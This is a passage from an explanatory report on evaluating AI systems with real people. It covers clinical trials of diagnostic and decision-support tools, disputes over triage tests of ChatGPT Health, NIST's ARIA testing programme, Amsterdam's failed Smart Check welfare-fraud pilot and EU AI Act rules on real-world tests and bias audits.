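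Another Google system, AMIE, interviewed real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each conversation by video link, ready to stop it if the patient seemed in danger or distress, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The clinician due to see the patient then received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

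The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. Patients were highly satisfied and felt more positive about AI afterwards, and the clinicians found the output useful. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three suggestions included it in 75%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans as similar in overall quality to the clinicians', although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

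This is good evidence that such a trial can run safely under close supervision. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised use, because even if 3% of conversations were dangerous, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental-health complaints, people whose primary language was not English and people who had only a phone. The trial had no control group, and clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before the visit, which may have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers later used to judge it.

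### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

The most thorough clinic trial tested AI Consult, a tool for clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients at these clinics see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert requires the officer to read a warning before continuing.

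*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Officers had to click a button to consult the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic, but initially planned to run them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda moved the checks to the moment when an officer finishes a section of the notes. Tests also uncovered a fault in which dismissing one red alert triggered another.

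In a study of 39,849 visits, doctors who reviewed the notes found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for about every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning from the tool. But fuller notes can make care look better to reviewers, and patients whose officers had the tool were not significantly more likely to feel better. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

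Researchers mainly from Kenyan and British institutes, and three of the Penda staff behind the earlier study, then ran a randomised trial with patients' health as the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that 103 clinical officers worked with or without the tool while treating 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The AI group had more patients than the control group at some clinics and fewer at others. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helps patients recover, though it may help a little.

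Other results were better. Reviewers of 2,000 visits found that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient, a saving larger than the four cents it cost to run the model. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

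Officers may also have missed some of the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Underusing sound advice is the opposite of automation bias, and a newer model would not necessarily fix it.

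A larger trial might have found a benefit. Detecting a drop in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients in each group, before allowing for each officer treating many patients. A 14-day measure can also miss important successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a suspicious sound in an infant's heart during a visit. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch it and said the child would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

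### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They varied the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether friends or family had played down or exaggerated the problem, which gave 960 responses. For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

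ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed, an error called under-triage, in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies (33 of 64). This widely reported figure covers only two illnesses, each described with and without test results. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other well-known emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

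Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam because the prompt required the model to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. OpenAI likewise told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. In their first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on 17 cases they had written themselves. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with natural messages than with the exam format. For the asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, but in all attempts when they could answer freely.

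Their second experiment reversed the overall result. This time they used the original 60 cases with six models, and changed the wording and the answer format separately:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
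| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They now argue that the error rate depends heavily on the format, which their table supports. In emergencies, every free-text error was advice to see a doctor soon, often the same day, which the scorers counted as "within 24–48 hours". Across all cases, 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, for example telling the patient to go to hospital if a glucose reading was high, and a four-letter scale cannot record such answers. The doctor who checked the scoring also disagreed that the asthma case clearly required the emergency department.

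The designs suit different questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed one detail of a case at a time, which is a strong test of whether that detail matters. In borderline cases, a remark from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. A suicide helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking pills, but in none when the same message included normal blood results. These findings do not depend on the disputed emergency rate. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the results do not rule out bias in the product, because they are compatible with an under-triage rate up to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

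The replies from Fraile Navarro and colleagues can show how much a test's format affects its result. The team had no access to ChatGPT Health and tested other models, so the replies cannot show how often ChatGPT Health itself fails. They also cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how people or models score it.

Newer tests with written cases give different rates. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models under-triaged 5.5% to 6.7% of emergencies, depending on the analysis. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The cases differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

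None of these studies involved real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the chatbot to do worse with real users, because people leave out symptoms, as happened in the Oxford trial. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real users can also answer the chatbot's questions. Both effects are plausible, and only a trial with people can show which matters more. As a cheaper first step, Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest letting the model ask questions and receive scripted answers before it gives its recommendation. A later trial could recruit people who are about to call a medical advice line, let them consult the chatbot first, and have a nurse check every case before anyone acts on the advice.

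### NIST's ARIA programme

The American standards institute NIST is developing a general method for this kind of testing, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It combines three kinds of test. In model testing, a chatbot answers a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire.

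*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. One chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private information. Others planned meals around dietary restrictions or gave travel advice, where the danger was confidently stating something false.

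Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

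The scores can be compared within each row but not between applications. The television chatbot scored best on the fixed prompts and worst with ordinary users, who rated it more harshly than the annotators did. The meal planner had the opposite pattern, perhaps because its fixed prompts included awkward requests, such as a barbecue recipe for someone with a nut allergy. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. This rule is cautious, but it lets a few badly chosen prompts determine the result.

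The pilot shows that the three tests can disagree, but it does not yet show which of them best predicts harm in real use. The scores also lack margins of error. NIST plans to add these, along with ways to give some measures more weight than others. ARIA does not certify products, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes, so an organisation cannot use it to replace a trial with its own users. An organisation can already use the method, however, because the report includes the prompts, tester instructions and questionnaires.

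## Running a live pilot: Amsterdam's welfare model

In a live pilot, a system's outputs affect real decisions, so a mistake can delay the money someone needs for rent. The organisation therefore has to settle some questions before the first case, while it has no results to defend. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, is a good case to study because the city let outsiders examine the model and its results.

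### What to settle before the first case

The welfare office from the earlier examples would first decide which applications the model will screen, for how long, and what a flag may lead to. For instance, a flag might send a file to an investigator but not stop a payment. The office should base the number of applications on the smallest difference that would change its decision, since a pilot that runs for three months only because that is convenient may cover too few applications to detect that difference.

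A pilot also needs a comparison group. The cleanest method is to assign each incoming application at random to the model or to a caseworker. Investigators then check all the flagged files, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones, without knowing who or what selected them. Comparing the pilot with the previous year is easier, but if the benefit rules or the applicants have changed since then, the office can't tell which differences come from the model.

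A stopping rule specifies which results would end the pilot early and what the model must achieve to continue. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If managers test for a gap between two groups every week for ten weeks, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a perfectly fair model has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. The office should therefore fix the dates of these checks and require stronger evidence at each one. The rule should also cover unclear results, so that no one has to decide under pressure whether to stop or continue.

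The office prepares to reverse decisions by keeping enough caseworkers to take over immediately and by recording the model's version, score and label for every application. These records let it find the people affected and reopen their cases. It can pay a withheld benefit late, but it can't undo a home visit, which is a reason to restrict such visits during the pilot.

Finally, the office should name the person or body that will decide whether to continue. This should not be the team that built the model, which has spent years on it and will usually want more time.

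### Why Amsterdam tried

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, shortly before Dutch welfare algorithms became a national scandal. The government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, recounts this history. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague that another national system, SyRI, was unlawful on human-rights grounds. Rotterdam later suspended a welfare model after journalists found it biased against women, parents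 and people who were not native speakers of Dutch.

Amsterdam's existing process has problems too. A caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department, whose staff can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The investigation may delay payments. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

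The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and that a larger share of those flagged would have faulty applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to catch errors before they led to debt, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection.

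### The model and its training data

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff can see how much a feature such as assets raised an applicant's score.

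The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Also, more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The training cases were people somebody had already found suspicious, but the model would have to screen everyone.

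### Which errors to equalise

The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall evenly across groups, so it chose to equalise the false positive share. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its developers, gives a practical reason for using the false positive share. Calculating it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, while calculating a false positive rate would also require checking people who aren't under suspicion.

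The first model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. But the model treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of its flags against them were wrong.

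The gap looks smaller by the city's measure because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications was recorded as correct. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives these shares, which are 53% for Dutch applications and 40% for non-Dutch ones. A group with a smaller share of correct applications has proportionally fewer people who can be wrongly flagged, which lowers its false positive share. That is reasonable if the labels are right. But if investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some wrong flags would count as correct, and the model would look fairer than it was.

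In the handbook's decision tree, developers decide whether they trust the labels before they choose a measure based on errors. If they don't, the next option is counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the decision would change if, for example, the person's nationality were different. The city had reason to hesitate at that step, given what it had admitted about its labels.

### The Participation Council

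The city presented the project to its Participation Council in autumn 2021. The council advised the city on work and welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that "everyone was against it" from the start. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

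Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections from the council. The model used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It considered processing everyone's personal data to find a small number of irregularities disproportionate. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 7% above, because an application containing an honest mistake can also deserve investigation.

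The council's objections led the city to reduce the number of variables in the model and drop age and others that might introduce bias. But the council wanted the city to end the system rather than improve it, and the project continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but the objection about proportionality didn't depend on emotion, and removing variables didn't answer it.

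Elected politicians also had little say at this stage. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its vote.

### The test without consequences

Before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. This "pre-pilot" was close to a silent trial. It showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

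The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch nationals and women. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias, so it turned to reweighting. This technique leaves every training case in place but makes some count for more than others. In its standard form, a case from group $g$ with label $y$ gets the weight

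$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the cases, $P(y)$ is the label's share, and $P(g,y)$ is the share of cases with both. The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it really is. Here is an invented set of 1,000 files:

| | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 350 | 1.10 | 385 |
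| Western, in order | 350 | 0.90 | 315 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 200 | 0.825 | 165 |
| Non-Western, in order | 100 | 1.35 | 135 |

Before weighting, 50% of the Western files and 67% of the non-Western files are worth investigating. After weighting, the figure is 55% for both. During training, the penalty for a mistake is multiplied by the file's weight, so wrongly flagging a correct non-Western file now carries a penalty of 1.35 instead of 1. Features that merely separate the two groups therefore do less to reduce the total penalty. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions.

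Reweighting largely achieved its aim, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model also appeared better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look, with a 20% improvement in accuracy in internal tests.

 

The city had corrected only for nationality, so the model still wrongly flagged men more often. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The gap in false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong, also widened substantially. This makes sense because flags against Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, and reweighting pushed the model to flag more borderline Western cases and fewer borderline non-Western ones. That would make flags less reliable for Western applicants and more reliable for non-Western applicants.

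A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even if it can't close them all, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. Reweighting had little chance of narrowing several gaps at once, because it gives the model no new information about applicants.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that a model may be fair to migrants on average but still unfair to migrant women. If the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes.

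The reweighted model's good result also seems to have come from the same pre-pilot applications that had exposed the bias. The hospital team in Toronto ran a second silent trial on new scans after repairing its kidney model. Amsterdam could have done the same with applications from later in 2022, but it went on to a live pilot instead.

### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023. Accounts differ on the exact months, with starting dates from March to June. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating. If so, a colleague investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to keep them from trusting the model too much.

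Before the pilot results came in, the entry stated that the model selected applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The pilot did not confirm this. The number of investigations rose, although the purpose was to reduce it, and investigations were about as likely to find something as under the old process.

The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city later said that its own bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

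Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about the same counts, because if investigations rise and the share that find something stays about the same, wrongful investigations must rise too. The city may have used a different baseline, or counted only the people left after an employee had checked the flags. The journalists' version is better supported, because they designed the tests and received the counts for each group.

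Those counts also have weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports describes in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers and considers the results substantively the same.

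### Did caseworkers review the same applications?

The journalists' published accounts differ on whether the pilot had a comparison group. Pulitzer Center reports that a human would review each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

The city's register entry largely explains the disagreement. Every application went to Smart Check. Enforcement staff looked at the flagged ones, and income-support staff handled the rest and could still refer an application for investigation. A person therefore dealt with every file, as Pulitzer Center's account suggests, but only after the model had sorted it. The entry does not describe a caseworker screening the same file without knowing the model's label. It describes the procedure rather than what staff did each day, but it supports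 Lighthouse Reports on the point that matters for the comparison.

Any comparison with caseworkers must then rely mainly on earlier periods, so it can't separate the effect of the model from changes in who applied in 2023 or in how strictly investigators judged them. If the city had randomly assigned even a third of the applications to caseworkers, it would have had about 530 for comparison. That is too few to detect small gaps between groups, but enough to show a large difference in how many people each method sent to investigators.

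### Why the results changed

The threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Lighthouse Reports concludes that it was too low, because the model made many more false positives relative to false negatives than before. The training data make this plausible. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applications do, then a score of 0.56, corrected for the lower base rate, means a probability of about 9% that an application deserves investigation. To flag only applications with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are rough, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and nobody knows the true share.

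A higher threshold would have reduced the excess of flags, and Lighthouse Reports thinks it could easily have fixed the problem. But the model would also have missed more faulty applications, and the city would have needed new cases to find out whether having fewer flags was worth missing them. A higher threshold also might not have removed the bias.

The bias by nationality may have reversed because the reweighting overcorrected. The weights offset a difference between groups in the files of people staff had chosen to investigate. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same weights would be too strong and would shift wrong flags onto Dutch nationals. This doesn't directly explain the change for women, since the city did not reweight by gender. But retraining with new weights can change the influence of every feature, and some features, such as assets or housing, may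 differ between men and women.

The people judging the flags may also have affected the result. In the pre-pilot, experts re-examined applications whose outcome no longer mattered. In the pilot, employees with a normal workload decided about real applicants after seeing the model's label. Because "investigation-worthy" is a subjective label, a stricter or more lenient team could change the number of false positives even if the model stayed the same.

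The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, making women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the figure would be about 3%. So the same "22% more likely" could be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how common wrong flags were. The journalists also examined eight ways of dividing the applicants, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance. But most of the gaps reversed, which is harder to explain by chance in a single group.

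A larger pilot could have settled this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2%, the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many applicants as it had. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months, which would have been roughly enough at the pilot's pace. But the extension would also have meant another year of real investigations using a model that was already flagging too many people.

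### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

The city seems not to have agreed on how certain it needed to be about bias. Openresearch.amsterdam lists the pilot's goals as detecting more unlawful applications, reducing false positives and bias, and making decisions easier to explain, but gives no target figure for any of them. On 10 October 2023, after the pilot had ended, the city executive replied to a critical report by its audit office in City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It accepted the office's advice to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias to aim for, and agreed to approve high-risk algorithms itself.

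One view is that the test succeeded, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it didn't perform as intended, and stopped before it could affect many more. De Koning had said the plan was to "see if it was going to work" rather than to continue whatever happened. Few cities have been as open about a failure. But a second test that didn't expose applicants to real investigations might have revealed the same faults. The project had also cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

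Critics such as de Zwart and the Participation Council think the project was wrong from the start. In November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end it, arguing that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need to justify that risk. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted attention to go to the cost of living and the distrust recipients face. IJmker thought the money might have paid for more staff to contact people personally. No pilot result could have refuted these objections, because they concern what the city should prioritize and whether it may profile people in this way. A city can answer them only through a political decision, ideally before it starts building a model.

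Others regret the city's return to its old process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping the pilot was also a decision to return to caseworkers, whose selections the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates, and says her group had always argued this.

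Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the model did nothing about the caseworkers' bias, but that is a weak argument for keeping Smart Check. In the pilot, the model and the caseworkers wrongly flagged the same groups more often than others. The model also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers did, and found faulty applications at about the same rate. If it had halved the number of wrongful investigations for everyone, an uncertain gap between men and women might have been acceptable. But the alderman had little benefit to weigh against the risk, so ending the pilot seems the right decision on the evidence he had.

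The city has since planned a way to measure bias among its staff. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, Groot Wassink writes that nobody can rule out human bias and announces another pilot, this time without a model. Staff would keep checking cases that look suspicious and would also check people chosen at random. The random checks would show how often each group's files contain errors, which neither the caseworkers' selections nor Smart Check's training data could do. They would also subject some people to a check when nothing in their files looks wrong.

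## Following the law on real-world tests and bias audits

Amsterdam ran its pilot in 2023, before the European Union had an AI law, so the city itself set most of the rules for the test. A European city that repeated the pilot today would normally need an authority's approval and the applicants' consent. New York City has no such rules for tests, but an employer there may use an AI hiring tool only if an independent auditor has compared how often the tool selects people from different groups.

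### Which tests the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists some of these, including tools for choosing job applicants and for deciding who gets welfare benefits. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. A city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both the provider and the deployer.

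Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A city can therefore test a welfare model on stored files without following the Act, although data-protection law still applies. It loses the exemption once it tries the model on real applicants. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July changes marked, defines real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

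A test that follows the rules does not count as putting the system into service, so the provider can run it before meeting every requirement for a finished product. A pilot that breaks the rules does not get this exemption. How the definition of real-world testing applies to silent trials is less clear. They use live cases outside the laboratory, but the Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates", which hardly describes a patient whose record passes through a hidden model. A hospital planning such a trial would be wise to ask the authority first.

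### Approval, time limits and reversible outputs

Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme described below. The provider first submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The plan covers the test's aims, methods, place, population, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The provider also registers the test in an EU database. Tests in policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database.

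A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months after notifying the authority and explaining why. The extra 12 months that some of Amsterdam's team wanted would have exceeded this limit. A city that needs thousands of cases to detect a small gap between groups therefore has to work out in advance whether it will receive enough applications in a year. If not, it could run the test jointly with other cities.

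Qualified people with enough authority must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. Removing a flag from a file is easy, but undoing its consequences, such as a home visit, is harder. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and fix the problem at once or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without warning, and the provider is liable for any damage. Where a supplier tests its product at a welfare office, the two must sign an agreement that sets out their responsibilities.

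The July amendments extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices, but the article does not replace existing rules on testing those products or any ethical review. A new Article 60a covers a second group of products, including vehicles, aircraft and machinery. Each country can decide whether to allow real-world tests of these products under the Act, and must notify the European Commission of its rules before applying them. Most of Article 60's safeguards also apply to these tests, but the requirement for reversible outputs does not, which makes some sense because an action such as a car braking cannot be reversed.

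### Consent

Under Article 61, each subject must give informed consent before the test. The provider must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, any inconvenience, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. People may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and may ask for their data to be deleted. The provider keeps a dated record of the consent and gives each person a copy.

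Law enforcement can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and the provider must delete their data afterwards. The Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, so a welfare office that checks forms for mistakes probably can't use this exception.

Consent protects applicants but can distort the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error, and the model flags 80 of these along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. In a test on everyone, 53% of the flags would be wrong. Now suppose 80% of people with correct applications agree to take part, but only 40% of those with faulty ones. The test then covers 720 correct applications, of which the model flags 72, and 40 faulty ones, of which it flags 32. The share of wrong flags rises to 69%, although the model is the same. The office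 could check for this problem by comparing the people who agreed with those who refused, using only information it may lawfully use for that purpose.

People may also not be fully free to refuse a request from the office that decides on their rent money. The request should therefore come from someone who does not handle their application, and caseworkers should not learn who refused.

### Regulatory sandboxes

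A provider can instead test in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority agrees on a plan with the provider and supervises the work for a limited time. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. The Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for certain systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

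Providers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines for breaking the AI Act, but they still have to pay for damage they cause. The authority can suspend the test if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk. At the end, the authority writes a report, which counts in the provider's favour when the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Small companies normally take part free of charge.

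Article 59 also lets providers use personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop systems in the public interest, in areas such as health or public services. This processing must not lead to decisions about the people in the data, so Article 59 could support a silent trial of a welfare model but not a live pilot. The consent rules in Article 61 apply to tests outside sandboxes. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the provider agree on safeguards, which might allow a more representative test, though data-protection law could still require consent or another legal basis.

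### Sensitive data for finding bias

An auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing each person's ethnicity, but European data-protection law generally forbids using this information without a specific justification. The same restriction applies to data on health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things. It doesn't apply to gender, age or nationality, which fall under the law's ordinary rules.

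The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a now extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the example of scoring tools for public permits or licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

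To use sensitive data, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must secure the sensitive data, limit who can see them, and record why it needed them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion makes repeat audits harder, since an organisation that replaces its model a year later may have to collect the data again.

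The organisation also may not pass the data to other parties or let them have access, which could be an obstacle for outside auditors. The organisation could solve this by running the auditors' code itself, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. Article 4a permits but does not require bias testing for deployers and for systems that are not high-risk.

### Assessing effects on rights

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. They have to describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm it might do, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify the market surveillance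 authority of the results.

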